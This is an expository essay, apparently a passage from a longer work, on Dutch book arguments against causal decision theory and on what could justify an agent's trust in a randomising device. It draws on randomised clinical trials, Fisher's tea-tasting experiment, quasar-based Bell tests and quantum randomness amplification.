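Betting arguments are meant to show that the mismatch leaves the agent worse off even by its own standards. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money however things turn out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives some statement a probability below zero. If the probability is −0.1, the agent will pay someone 10 cents and also agree to pay them $1 if the statement is true. It loses $1.10 if the statement is true and 10 cents if it is false.

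In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski constructs a Dutch book for the version of Death in Damascus in which Death foresees even a mental coin toss. A man who follows CDT still thinks he has an even chance of surviving. As he chooses a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. Its expected value under CDT is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it. After he acts, but before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now conditions on what he has done, is sure that Death will find him, and accepts. He has paid 1 and received 0.5, and the two payments of 3 would cancel if he survived, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

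The man buys the first bet even though he can foresee all this. The bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not the man accepts the first, so according to CDT, refusing the first would not save him any money. If he followed EDT, he would avoid the loss because he would give the first bet no chance of paying out.

A bookmaker can exploit the man even if Death is fallible. If Death foresees one draw in ten, the man's conditional chance of surviving is 0.45, but the chance CDT uses is still 0.5. A bet that pays 3 if he survives is therefore worth 1.50 to him as he decides and 1.35 afterwards, so a bookmaker can make almost 0.15 by selling it to him and buying it back. If Death foresees no draws, the two values are equal and the bookmaker can't profit this way.

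Alex Appel objected that adding bets can change which act is best. In his version of the cosmic-ray example, an agent can take a left-hand path worth 0 or a right-hand path worth −10. It goes right only if a cosmic ray damages it, and the damage lowers its payoff by a further 1,000. The causal expectation for going right is therefore about −10 and the conditional expectation −1,010. To exploit the difference, the bookmaker needs the agent to go right, so he might charge 1 for a bet that pays 12 if it goes right undamaged. But going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so an undamaged agent now goes right too. Going right is no longer a sign of damage, so the bookmaker can no longer exploit the difference.

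Demski replied that the bets can be too small to affect the choice of path. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays one millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if a ray hits it and it goes right. As it decides to go left, it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth, because the bet pays nothing on the left-hand path, and so loses nine tenths of a millionth. However, CDT recommends this sale only to an agent that goes left. For one that goes right, the bet is still worth about two millionths, so CDT recommends keeping it.

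Demski's revised 2020 argument uses a bet that CDT recommends selling no matter what else the agent does. Suppose an act a has causal expectation c and a lower conditional expectation e.

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a certificate for a price of 2d. If the agent does a, the certificate pays c − U, where U is the utility that results apart from the bets. If this is negative, the agent owes the money. If the agent does anything else, the certificate pays nothing.
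2. The agent has not yet acted, so it uses ordinary conditional probabilities and values the certificate at P(a)(c − e). It buys if 2d is less than this.
3. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for d. Under CDT, the certificate is worth c − c = 0 if the agent does a, and also 0 if it does something else. The agent sells and has lost d whichever act it chose.

If e is higher than c, the bookmaker reverses the sign of the payment. In the smoking case with a 1% leak and an even mixture, c is −490 and e is −495. The certificate pays the agent 500 if it smokes and has the lesion, and costs it 500 if it smokes and doesn't have the lesion. Beforehand, the certificate is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent might pay 2 for it. When the agent decides, CDT puts the probability of the lesion at one half for either act. The agent then values the certificate at zero and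 sells it for 1, losing 1 overall. The argument needs the leak but no predictor. With a perfect device and a known strategy, the certificate would be worthless from the start.

Alex Mennen doubts that the loss is certain. Suppose an agent must explore every act with a small probability and chooses only what to do the rest of the time. It buys a certificate for an act it would take only when exploring, then decides to do something else and sell the certificate. If exploration overrides that decision, the sale may not go through, so the agent may still hold the certificate in the only rounds where it is worth anything. Demski replies that he is criticising CDT's advice, and CDT advises selling alongside every act, even if some agents can't follow that advice.

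This dispute depends on the distinction between the decision D and the act A. A leak can make an agent smoke without making it sell. Another commenter suggested treating the agent's decision as its act and anything that interferes afterwards as part of the environment. CDT would then value the certificate according to everything that might follow from deciding to abstain, including smoking by accident, and might advise keeping it.

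### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler case with only one decision. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no random device that she can't predict. Whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $0.25 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

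CDT recommends buying. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would take nothing, the first box, or the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. Buying that box has a causal expectation of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

In the second scenario, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it, as an outsider would, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers, but he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. Even a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

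An unpredictable coin helps the buyer in the original offer. If he tosses it to choose a box, he finds the money at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin to both boxes, and only permits it when the boxes look equally good. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also obeys CDT and still loses. The seller can also change her rules:

| Offer | What CDT recommends | Buyer's average result |
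|---|---|---|
| Buyer has no unpredictable coin | Buy a box | −$0.25 |
| Buyer has a coin | Buy a box, by coin toss if the boxes look equally good | At least $0.50 if he tosses |
| Seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a toss | Possibly buy nothing | $0 if he buys nothing |
| Seller empties both boxes if she sees a toss | Buy a box without tossing | −$0.25 |

In the third row, the buyer may suspect that the seller expected him to toss and so left both boxes empty. No option is then ratifiable, since a buyer who was sure he would toss would rather buy nothing. In the last row, tossing causes the loss of the money, so even CDT advises against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that watching for a coin toss is at least as realistic as predicting a choice.

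The seller can profit if her predictions are even slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box and still make money on average. Suppose the buyer uses an unpredictable coin, except that 1% of the time something she can read in advance fixes his choice. Her accuracy is then 50.5%. With a prize of $2.01, she earns about half a cent per sale, while the purchase is worth half a cent to the buyer according to CDT. Most people are much more predictable than this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

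Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first scenario a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they don't conclude that everyone must adopt EDT. A buyer might consider several sets of probabilities reasonable and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. Each box is probably empty under at least one of these sets, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns $1,000 more under every set, so he still takes both boxes. He avoids the seller's trap without making his causal expectations equal his conditional ones.

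### Is an agent answerable for its later choices?

Causalists can also question whether a loss spread over two decisions shows that either decision was wrong. Schwarz discusses a case of Ahmed's in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. An agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

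| Choice and bet | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time of the bet, the agent knows which boxes it took and trusts the predictor, so it bets "right". That leaves the first and third rows. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth row beats the first and the second beats the third. An agent that follows CDT at each step therefore makes a pair of choices that it knows is worse than another pair.

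Schwarz replies that an agent controls only what it is doing now and should treat its own later acts like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with a worse result than if both had cooperated, but neither could have produced the better result alone. The same reply would apply to Demski's bets and the $0.20 payment, since the agent in those cases never chooses both transactions together.

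Choosing a whole plan and choosing one step at a time can still lead to different acts when the agent has an unforeseeable coin. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz lets the agent toss such a coin to decide how many boxes to take. If the agent had to choose a whole plan, its only rational choice would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which earns $75 on average if the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If it chooses one step at a time, it can take one box, bet "right" and collect $125. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends this because it selects the best ratifiable option at each step. The agent does better with less control over the whole sequence, because it can then sincerely intend to take one box, and the predictor fills that box.

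A commenter named Dmitri put a harder case to Schwarz. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor leaves the box it expects the agent to end up with empty, puts $100 in the next, and puts a bill for $100 in the third. If x is the agent's probability of keeping its first choice, then under CDT keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. The agent therefore always pays the $60, and because the predictor foresaw this, it ends up with an empty box. Schwarz answers that an agent that picks its first box by a draw the predictor can't foresee should not exchange it. All three predictions are then equally likely, so the exchange gains nothing on average and costs $60. If the predictor can foresee the draw, Schwarz agrees that the agent must exchange, and calls the case "still worrying".

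Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some changes of mind are harmless. Before a predictor examines an agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing. Afterwards it recommends two-boxing, because committing can no longer influence the prediction. EDT changes its advice in a similar way when an agent sees into a transparent box. But in their own scenario, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify the change. Schwarz's reply may still excuse the $0.20 payment, but it doesn't help with the first scenario, where the buyer makes only one decision and, as soon as he has paid, expects to have lost money.

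### Agents that would not replace themselves

Demski also draws on attempts to describe agents that would be content to keep their own way of choosing. Researchers call this property tiling, because such an agent could build a successor like itself, which could build another, and so on. Eisenstat proved a tiling result for agents built on logical inductors. Its main assumption, as Appel explains it, is that the agent learns that the value of "whatever I choose" equals the value of the particular act it chooses. If the best act seems worth 0.7, the agent must expect 0.7 overall. The assumption fails in the pennies game against an opponent who sees the move, because each move seems worth 1/2 to the agent while it can learn to expect 0 overall.

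The assumption holds if the agent can predict its own act, but no designer can guarantee that, because someone could offer the agent $100 minus an amount that rises with how strongly it expected to do what it does. The assumption also holds if the causal and conditional expectations are equal. In that case, if one act is clearly better than the rest, the agent can predict that it will choose it, and if several acts are about equally good, the agent's overall expectation is their common value. Errors for different acts might also happen to cancel out, which Demski considers odd but can't rule out. Equal expectations are therefore enough for the result, but he has not shown that they are necessary.

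The result is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that satisfies it will not envy another agent's acts but might still want to become that agent. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, asks for money if it lands tails, and pays a larger sum if it lands heads, but only to agents that would have paid on tails. An agent that refuses on tails has no reason to envy the act of paying, yet before the toss it would prefer to be an agent that pays. Appel's own result does deal with agents that rewrite themselves and relies on a similar assumption, but Demski describes it as very preliminary.

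### Acts that never happen

All these arguments weaken as an act becomes rarer. The certificate for an act is worth P(a)(c − e), so if c − e is 5, a bookmaker can extract up to 2.5 when the act has probability one half, but only up to 0.005 when it has probability 0.001. If the act never happens, the certificate is worth nothing and the agent has no results to compare with its expectations. The theories can therefore still recommend different acts. In XOR Blackmail, a CDT agent refuses to pay and an EDT agent pays, and abramdemski notes that each correctly predicts the result of its own act.

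Taylor's COEDT can supply the missing conditional expectations as limits, but that doesn't show why causal expectations should equal them. Demski tried reversing the bets, so that the bookmaker pays the agent to take a certificate for an act it will not do and later charges the agent to give up the certificate. A CDT agent would rather do the act and pay the charge than do the act and keep the certificate. Since the agent doesn't do the act, the bookmaker never collects the charge.

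A defender of CDT can suppose that a rational agent always knows what it will do. Demski replies that realistic agents usually don't know, and that CDT is meant to advise all agents, including those that explore. The supposition also conflicts with CDT's usual answer in Death in Damascus, which leaves the man uncertain which city he will go to.

These arguments don't make a random device more reliable, even for acts that do happen. They also tend to bring CDT's answers into line with EDT's, because the bookmaker's threat is to CDT. Demski's theorem does the reverse. At a 1% leak and 1% exploration, an agent could escape exploitation by adopting EDT's values and favouring abstaining by about 160, although smoking would still gain it 10. The agent would no longer be willing to distinguish causes from signs, but the leak would remain.

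### A full box that the agent sees only if it leaves the other

In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski gave up the view that EDT and CDT should agree in this way. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, this time with a perfect predictor, changed his mind. The small box holds $100, and the large one holds $1,000 only if a simulation of the agent, shown two full boxes, takes the large one alone.

A real agent that sees a full large box therefore never takes both, even if it explores, because the box would be empty if the simulated agent had explored by taking both. Because two-boxing in front of a full box has probability zero, the arguments from learning and betting don't limit what the agent believes about it. Demski shows how arbitrary the result can be for LIEDT, the agent that uses a logical inductor to calculate EDT's values. If a rich trader in the inductor's market bets that two-boxing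 would be disastrous, the agent takes one box. If the trader bets instead that it would be wonderful, the agent is disposed to take both, and sees a full box only in rounds when it is about to explore one-boxing. In both cases, the agent becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one.

The natural remedy is for the agent to consider that it may be in the simulation. Suppose it expects to take one box, thinks it equally likely to be simulated or real, and cares only about the real agent's money. If it is simulated, taking one box earns the real agent $1,000 instead of $100. If it is real, taking one box costs $100. One-boxing is better by 0.5 × 900 − 0.5 × 100 = $400, even under CDT. But the causal graphs in Demski's theorem cannot represent this doubt, because an agent in them takes whatever it observes to be true.

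Demski saw no reason to allow the doubt here and forbid it elsewhere, and allowing it everywhere leads towards updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. Taylor had shown that CDT can reproduce UDT's policies if the agent assigns probabilities to being each of its copies in a particular way, and Caspar Oesterheld had found a matching result for EDT with a different assignment. Demski at first treated all three as equivalent, but later accepted the researcher Wei Dai's correction that they are not, because UDT is better at coordinating an agent's choices across situations.

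He also came to doubt how much the Dutch book proved. It penalises an agent for choosing differently at different times, but EDT also does this in other problems, and he asked why only one kind of inconsistency should count. He kept the idea behind the learning argument, that an agent should eventually correct any expectation that its results keep contradicting. He also suggested a new source of evidence: an agent can run its own program on an imaginary full box, find that it would take both boxes, and notice that the real box is empty in such rounds. He had no working method for learning from this, and in a later note at the top of the post he withdrew his support for the direction it proposes, though not for most of its observations.

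### Equal without being the same calculation

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) returns to a form of the agreement. He again uses the Dutch book to argue that causal expectations should equal conditional ones, but now says an agent should not calculate one from the other. His reason is Troll Bridge, where an agent that values crossing by its conditional expectation talks itself out of a safe crossing.

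Suppose instead that the agent has a separate causal expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. In the troll argument, the agent supposes that it has a proof that crossing leads to −10. This would lower its conditional expectation, but its causal expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The existence of a proof therefore no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent never finds such a proof. Its conditional expectation for crossing can therefore also be 10. The two expectations agree in every situation that arises and differ only under the false supposition that the agent has such a proof.

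It is difficult to say what would keep them equal. Suppose that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and the other box always holds $1. On one causal hypothesis, the prediction is fixed, so two-boxing always earns $1 more. On another, one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1. Whenever the agent takes one box and gets $10, the first hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have earned $11, and nothing the agent observes can refute this. A trader that bet on two-boxing earning $1 loses its money. Correct forecasts for the acts the agent took are not enough to eliminate the first hypothesis, because in every round there is an act it did not take.

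Demski wanted to refund bets about any act the agent doesn't take, so that only forecasts about real acts win or lose money. Ordinary conditional bets work this way, but they are also affected by proofs about what an act implies, which would bring the troll argument back. He wanted bets that such proofs don't affect, but had not yet constructed them. Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail no longer count against the agreement in this scheme, because he assigned them to the separate problem of choosing policies without updating on observations.

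He also describes how an agent might learn to use a randomising device without first assuming that it works. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can predict every decision the agent makes but not what its device draws. The agent treats "play rock" and "let the device choose each move with probability one third" as separate options and keeps track of how each scores. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, playing rock scores −1 and using the device averages 0. If the opponent could foresee the draw in a tenth of the rounds, the device would average −0.1, and the agent would learn that too.

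## What could justify trust in a source of randomness?

An opponent in rock-paper-scissors who could foresee an agent's random draws would win too often, and the agent would notice. Other failures of implementability don't show up in the agent's score. For example, someone with the lesion loses 1,000 units whether or not the lesion also influences how their coin lands. To rely on a random device, an agent therefore needs some reason besides its score to believe that nothing it cares about influences the draw.

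### Testing the output

Suppose a manufacturer tosses a fair coin a million times and copies the results onto two memory cards. It builds one card into an agent's randomising device, which reads out the results in order, and sells the other to a predictor. The agent can test its device for equal numbers of heads and tails, for long runs, or for any other pattern. The device will pass as often as a real coin would, because its results came from one, even though the predictor knows every draw in advance.

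More tests of this kind would not help, because they use only the outputs. To find a leak, the agent has to compare the draws with the hidden factor, which can take many rounds. By this reference's calculation, a 1% leak at an even mixture makes the lesion one percentage point more common among smoking rounds than among abstaining rounds. In 40,000 rounds, chance typically produces a gap of about half a point, so the leak would be barely detectable. If the agent smokes in 1% of rounds, a leak of 0.04% produces the same gap and is enough to cancel EDT's preference for smoking. The agent then needs about a million rounds to detect the leak, because it must have smoked in about 10,000 of them. It must also be able to observe the lesion eventually, and it must have thought of checking for it. Finding no leak from the lesion is no evidence about a predictor or a gene that nobody has considered.

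### Knowing how the device works

Knowing how a source of randomness works can justify trusting it, even when the agent hasn't measured every factor that might affect the outcome. *Arguments for Randomizing* (1983) considers a bet on balls drawn from an urn and argues that any sophisticated bettor would insist on mixing the balls first. Without mixing, the draws depend on how the balls happen to lie, which the bettor knows little about. Mixing justifies the usual calculation because whoever filled the urn can't control where each ball ends up.

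A person's arbitrary choice is a poor substitute for physical mixing. *Fisher's Game with the Devil* (Senn, 1994) discusses an example from a 1938 letter by Ronald Fisher, the statistician who did most to promote random assignment in experiments. An experimenter testing for telepathy thinks of the queen of diamonds and asks thousands of radio listeners to guess the card. More than one in 52 will be right, because people guess red cards more often than black ones. If the experimenter picked a red card because of the same preference, the choice and the guesses have a common cause, which drawing the card from a shuffled pack would remove.

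Each kind of device can fail in different ways. A lesion that makes someone's hand unsteady will change how individual coin tosses land, but probably without favouring heads, since the result depends on tiny differences in speed and spin. A person who tosses again after an unwelcome result is a bigger problem. In a pseudorandom generator, the seed determines every draw. If the program takes its seed from a clock, the draws have no connection with the lesion unless the lesion affects when the program starts. But anyone who knows the starting time and the rule can compute every draw. With a quantum device, on the orthodox account, no earlier fact settles the result, so a predictor has nothing to read in advance. Something could still interfere with the detector or the wire that carries its signal.

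The effect of a leak also depends on where in the mechanism it occurs. An agent that wants to smoke about 1% of the time could toss a coin seven times and smoke only if every toss lands heads, a one in 128 chance. Suppose the lesion, or its absence, fixes each toss independently with probability 1%, producing heads if the lesion is present and tails if it is not. One head is then 1.02 times as likely with the lesion as without it, and seven heads are about 1.15 times as likely. Smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 50% to about 53.5%, and EDT favours abstaining by about 25. When a 1% leak acted directly on the final choice, at a similar smoking rate, the probability rose to 67% and EDT favoured abstaining by 160. An agent told that a device is "99% reliable" therefore also needs to know which step fails in the remaining 1%.

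### Fisher's argument for random assignment

Experimenters have argued over similar questions for nearly a century. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, imagines a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and asks her to pick the four that had the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference should pick the right four one time in 70.

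The cups will differ in other ways, such as thickness, temperature and the strength of the tea. Fisher points out that nobody can list all these differences, let alone remove them. If the cups with the milk in first also contained sugar, a woman who noticed only the sugar could separate the two groups perfectly, but would have to guess which had the milk in first. She would be completely right half the time and completely wrong the other half, instead of being right once in 70.

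Suppose that all the other differences are already in place, and that they make her certain to choose four particular cups. If the experimenter then selects at random which four cups get the milk first, the chance that she picks the right ones is still one in 70. The experimenter doesn't need to know what the differences are, provided they don't influence the random selection. Fisher also requires that any later differences between the cups result from the order of the milk and tea or from differences already randomised, or else arise independently of that order. The troll who blew up the bridge whenever an agent crossed as an experiment would violate this requirement, because the draw affected the result by a route other than the act.

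In the same 1938 letter, Fisher wrote of the plots in a farming trial, "Let the Devil choose the yields." If the experimenter assigns treatments at random afterwards, the Devil can't bias the result. Senn turns this into a game about an asthma patient who takes a drug on four occasions and a placebo on four others. The doctor who measures the patient's breathing plays the Devil and can report any numbers he likes, but he doesn't know which treatment comes when.

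In one version, the experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between two sequences that the doctor knows, drug-placebo-placebo-drug-placebo-drug-drug-placebo and its mirror image. The doctor reports high readings on the first, fourth, sixth and seventh occasions and low readings on the others, so a worthless drug will look perfectly effective half the time. If the experimenter instead chooses at random from all 70 sequences, the same reports produce that result only one time in 70. The assignment is independent of the doctor's numbers in both versions, so neither violates implementability, but they differ in how often the experimenter can be fooled by luck.

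### Bad luck and hidden influence

The philosopher Peter Urbach argued in 1985 that physical randomising has no special value. He thought experimenters should make the groups alike on every factor they think might matter, and then assign patients by any method they have no reason to distrust, such as order of arrival or the side on which patients part their hair. Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, reached a similar conclusion when he questioned the weight that evidence-based medicine gives to randomised trials. He granted that random assignment is unlikely to leave the groups unbalanced on any given factor. But there may be indefinitely many factors, so the chance of an imbalance on at least one may be high. With 20 independent factors and a 5% chance of a serious imbalance on each, for example, that chance is about 64%.

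Senn (2012) replies in *Randomization, ratios and rationality* that the experimenter is interested in only one variable, the outcome. An imbalance on one factor can cancel an imbalance on another, and it is their combined effect on the outcome that matters. Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, likewise argues that randomising balances the combined impact of confounders in a statistical sense. Randomising allows the experimenter to calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce, although the groups in any particular trial may still differ.

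David Papineau defended randomised trials by separating two inferences. Experimenters first infer probabilities from a sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead them. They then infer causes from those probabilities. For this second step, Papineau relies on the principle that correlated quantities must be causally linked. If people who take a drug have a higher probability of recovering, either the drug helps them or something influences both who takes it and who recovers. Random assignment rules out such a common influence, however many factors affect recovery, because none of them affects who gets the drug.

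If 1,000 people in the lesion case toss a fair coin to decide whether to smoke, luck will typically make the lesion about three percentage points more common in one group than in the other. That gap changes average utility by about 30 units, three times the benefit of smoking, so the trial could easily give the wrong result. With a million people, the typical gap falls to a tenth of a percentage point. But a 1% leak in the coin adds a gap of one percentage point on average, whatever the size of the trial. The leak is therefore a greater danger than luck in large trials, though not in small ones, and only the leak is a failure of implementability.

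*Causal Inference in Biomedical Research* similarly argues that the purpose of randomising is to prevent systematic bias, so it is a mistake to object that randomising can't guarantee comparable groups. Experimenters can also reduce chance differences between groups by sorting people by factors they can observe and randomising within each category. An agent does something similar when it records its inclination before tossing a coin.

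Assignment in real trials is sometimes not fully random. Senn cites a comparison of medical studies by Chalmers and colleagues, which found some evidence of biased assignment even in trials described as randomised, unless they were also blind. Some doctors probably knew which treatment the next patient was due to get and interfered, which would have made their opinion of the patient a second direct cause of the treatment. Senn (2013) agrees with Worrall that randomised trials can't supply all the evidence medicine needs, but thinks Worrall's criticisms go too far.

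### Ignorance is enough for agreement but not for learning

Urbach's alternative shows that an agent may want two different things from its randomiser. Suppose an agent chose its act by the side on which it parts its hair, and had no reason to connect this with the lesion. It would give the lesion the same probability whichever act it chose, so EDT and CDT would agree. They would also agree if the agent suspected a leak from the lesion to the parting but had no idea whether it promoted or discouraged smoking. If the agent thought the two effects equally likely and equally strong, they would cancel, and smoking would be no evidence for or against the lesion.

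But this agreement ends once the agent has seen enough rounds to learn the leak's direction, because its probabilities for the lesion will then differ between the two acts. If it doesn't know that the lesion came first, it may conclude that smoking causes the lesion.

A way of sorting people that looks arbitrary can be connected with other influences on the outcome. In 1991 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth to estimate how an extra year of school affects earnings. American school-leaving laws linked birth date to time spent in school, and the date seemed to have no other connection with pay, an assumption many other economists accepted. Two decades later, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that season of birth is connected with other influences on earnings. Similarly, a foreign researcher in India might assign people to groups by letters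 in their surnames without knowing that surnames reflect caste.

*Comments on "Randomization and the Design of Experiments" by P. Urbach* (1987) argues that randomising frees an experimenter's conclusions from the unknown physical details behind the observations. That is a strong reason to prefer a well-understood coin to a variable that merely seems irrelevant, since an experimenter who doesn't know what makes people ill can still know a lot about coins. But the experimenter now needs knowledge of the coin instead of the patients. Using a second device to choose the first leads to the same regress as choosing the mixture did.

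### Settings chosen by distant quasars

Physicists have gone to greater lengths than anyone else to exclude hidden influences on a random choice. In a Bell test, a source sends out pairs of photons, one to each of two stations. Each station measures its photon in one of two ways and gets +1 or −1. For each of the four combinations of settings, let E be the share of pairs with matching results minus the share with different results. If each photon carried properties that fixed its results, and no influence could travel faster than light, then

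S = |E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂|

could not be above 2. Quantum theory allows values up to about 2.83, and experiments regularly find values above 2.

This limit depends on an assumption much like implementability, that the settings are independent of the photons' hidden properties. If some mechanism influenced both, it could send out photons whose results match under three combinations of settings and differ under the fourth, and S would reach 4 without any quantum effects. Experimenters usually pick the settings with random number generators close to the experiment, so a common cause could have acted as recently as microseconds earlier.

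Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, used light from two quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects, to select the measurement settings. They collected the light with two telescopes on the island of La Palma. At each station, a reddish photon from the quasar selected one setting and a bluish photon the other. In 17 minutes of measurements, S was 2.65. The light had left one quasar 7.78 billion years earlier and the other 12.21 billion years earlier, so any mechanism that matched the settings to the entangled photons must have acted at least 7.78 billion years ago. An earlier test with light from stars in our galaxy had pushed this limit back only about 600 years.

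The quasar test excluded such a mechanism from 96% of the region of space and time that could have influenced the experiment, but it remains possible in the other 4%. Something could have influenced both quasars if it acted at least 13.15 billion years ago, within about 650 million years of the Big Bang. *Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons* (2013), which proposed tests of this kind, explains why such a conspiracy would be strange. Information about the quasars would have to survive across cosmic distances, and the source of the photon pairs would have to respond to that information and not to everything else in the source's past.

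Rauch and colleagues also had to make the more ordinary assumptions that nothing had selectively altered or previewed the colours of the quasar photons on the way, and that the photons reaching the telescopes were a fair sample. They still had to trust their equipment, even though the source was billions of years old. Sky glow and false signals in the detectors could also select a setting, so the team measured how often this happened by pointing each telescope at a dark patch of sky nearby.

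An agent could choose its acts by the colour of quasar light, and no lesion could have influenced the quasar. But the lesion might still affect whether the agent acts on the result. Two copies of the agent that watched the same quasar could also get the same result, so their acts would still be evidence about each other. The quasar also wouldn't help with Ahmed's bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe guarantees that the agent won't raise its arm. If determinism is true, light already on its way to the telescope was part of that state.

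### Making weak randomness stronger

An agent might try to improve an imperfect source instead of looking for a perfectly independent one. Colbeck and Renner proved that quantum experiments can do this. The problem is hard because the bias in each bit may depend on hidden facts and on all the earlier bits. No ordinary computation can produce even one perfectly random bit from such a source.

Their method uses the imperfect bits to choose settings for measurements on pairs of entangled particles, each with N possible settings. It then takes the results of the measurements as the new random bits. They measure the strength of the correlations by a quantity that is at least 1 for any classical source, while quantum theory predicts

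I = 2N sin²(π/4N)

With two settings on each side, I is about 0.59, and with 128 it is below 0.01. The smaller I is, the less anyone can learn about the results from anything outside the experiment.

More settings also require more imperfect bits, and each extra bit gives a hidden factor another chance to influence the choice. Doubling N roughly halves I but uses one more bit at each station. If k is the leak rate at an even mixture, the two extra bits can weaken the guarantee by a factor of up to ((1 + k)/(1 − k))². Doubling still improves the guarantee if this factor is below 2, which requires k to be below about 17%, or ε to be below 0.086 in Colbeck and Renner's units. If the agent has to check the correlations with the same imperfect bits, instead of assuming that quantum theory predicts them correctly, the limit on ε falls to 0.058, a leak rate of about 12%.

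*Full randomness from arbitrarily deterministic events* (2012) extends the result to sources with any amount of randomness above zero, but it covers only experiments without noise. Both results also depend on the no-signalling principle, which means that the choice of setting at one station does not change the probabilities of the outcomes at the other.

So an agent can start from the weaker belief that its coin has a leak of less than 17%, and end up with bits that are almost perfectly free. That is a large improvement on the smoking example, where a 1% leak was enough to make EDT indifferent. But if hidden facts completely determine every bit, the method has no randomness to amplify. Colbeck and Renner acknowledge that they see no way to exclude this, because nobody can rule out that the universe is deterministic. Their method also improves only the bits, so if the lesion makes the agent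 ignore the device in 1% of rounds, that leak remains even if the bits are perfect.

### Treating one's own choice as free

Some philosophers think a deliberating agent doesn't need a randomising device to separate its act from other causes. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in the early 1990s that our idea of causation comes from our experience of acting. Roughly, A is a cause of B if a free agent could bring about B by bringing about A. The agent considers the probability of B given A, supposing that A begins with its own free act and has no earlier causes. An agent deciding whether to smoke would then not treat its decision as a symptom of the lesion. It would put the probability of the lesion at 50% whether or not it smoked, and so it would smoke, as CDT recommends.

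Price (2011) develops a related view in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starting from David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally be 50% confident of heads. He made an exception for someone with a crystal ball that reveals the result. Price follows Ned Hall in dropping the exception and saying that, if such a crystal ball exists, the chances themselves are strange. He proposes the same treatment for causation. On his proposal, an agent's causal beliefs are whatever properly guides its probabilities for outcomes given its acts, so EDT and CDT can't recommend different acts.

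In versions of Newcomb's problem with a nearly supernatural predictor, Price concludes that causation is strange and the agent should take one box. In more realistic cases, he thinks that supporters of EDT should follow CDT. He expects critics to call this a verbal trick, and the charge has some merit for random devices. If "fair" implies that nobody has better information about the toss, then no predictor can do better than chance on a fair coin. But the agent still has to find out whether its own coin is fair in this sense.

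Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and denied that an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. One argument is that bets, which philosophers often use to measure belief, can't measure an agent's beliefs about these acts. A bet that pays $100 if the agent smokes gives it a reason to smoke, so the price it would pay for the bet doesn't show how likely it thought smoking was before the offer. Leonard Savage's classic decision theory doesn't assign probabilities to acts either. If P(a) does not exist, EDT can't calculate P(o | a) as P(o and a) / P(a), and the act can't count as evidence in the usual way.

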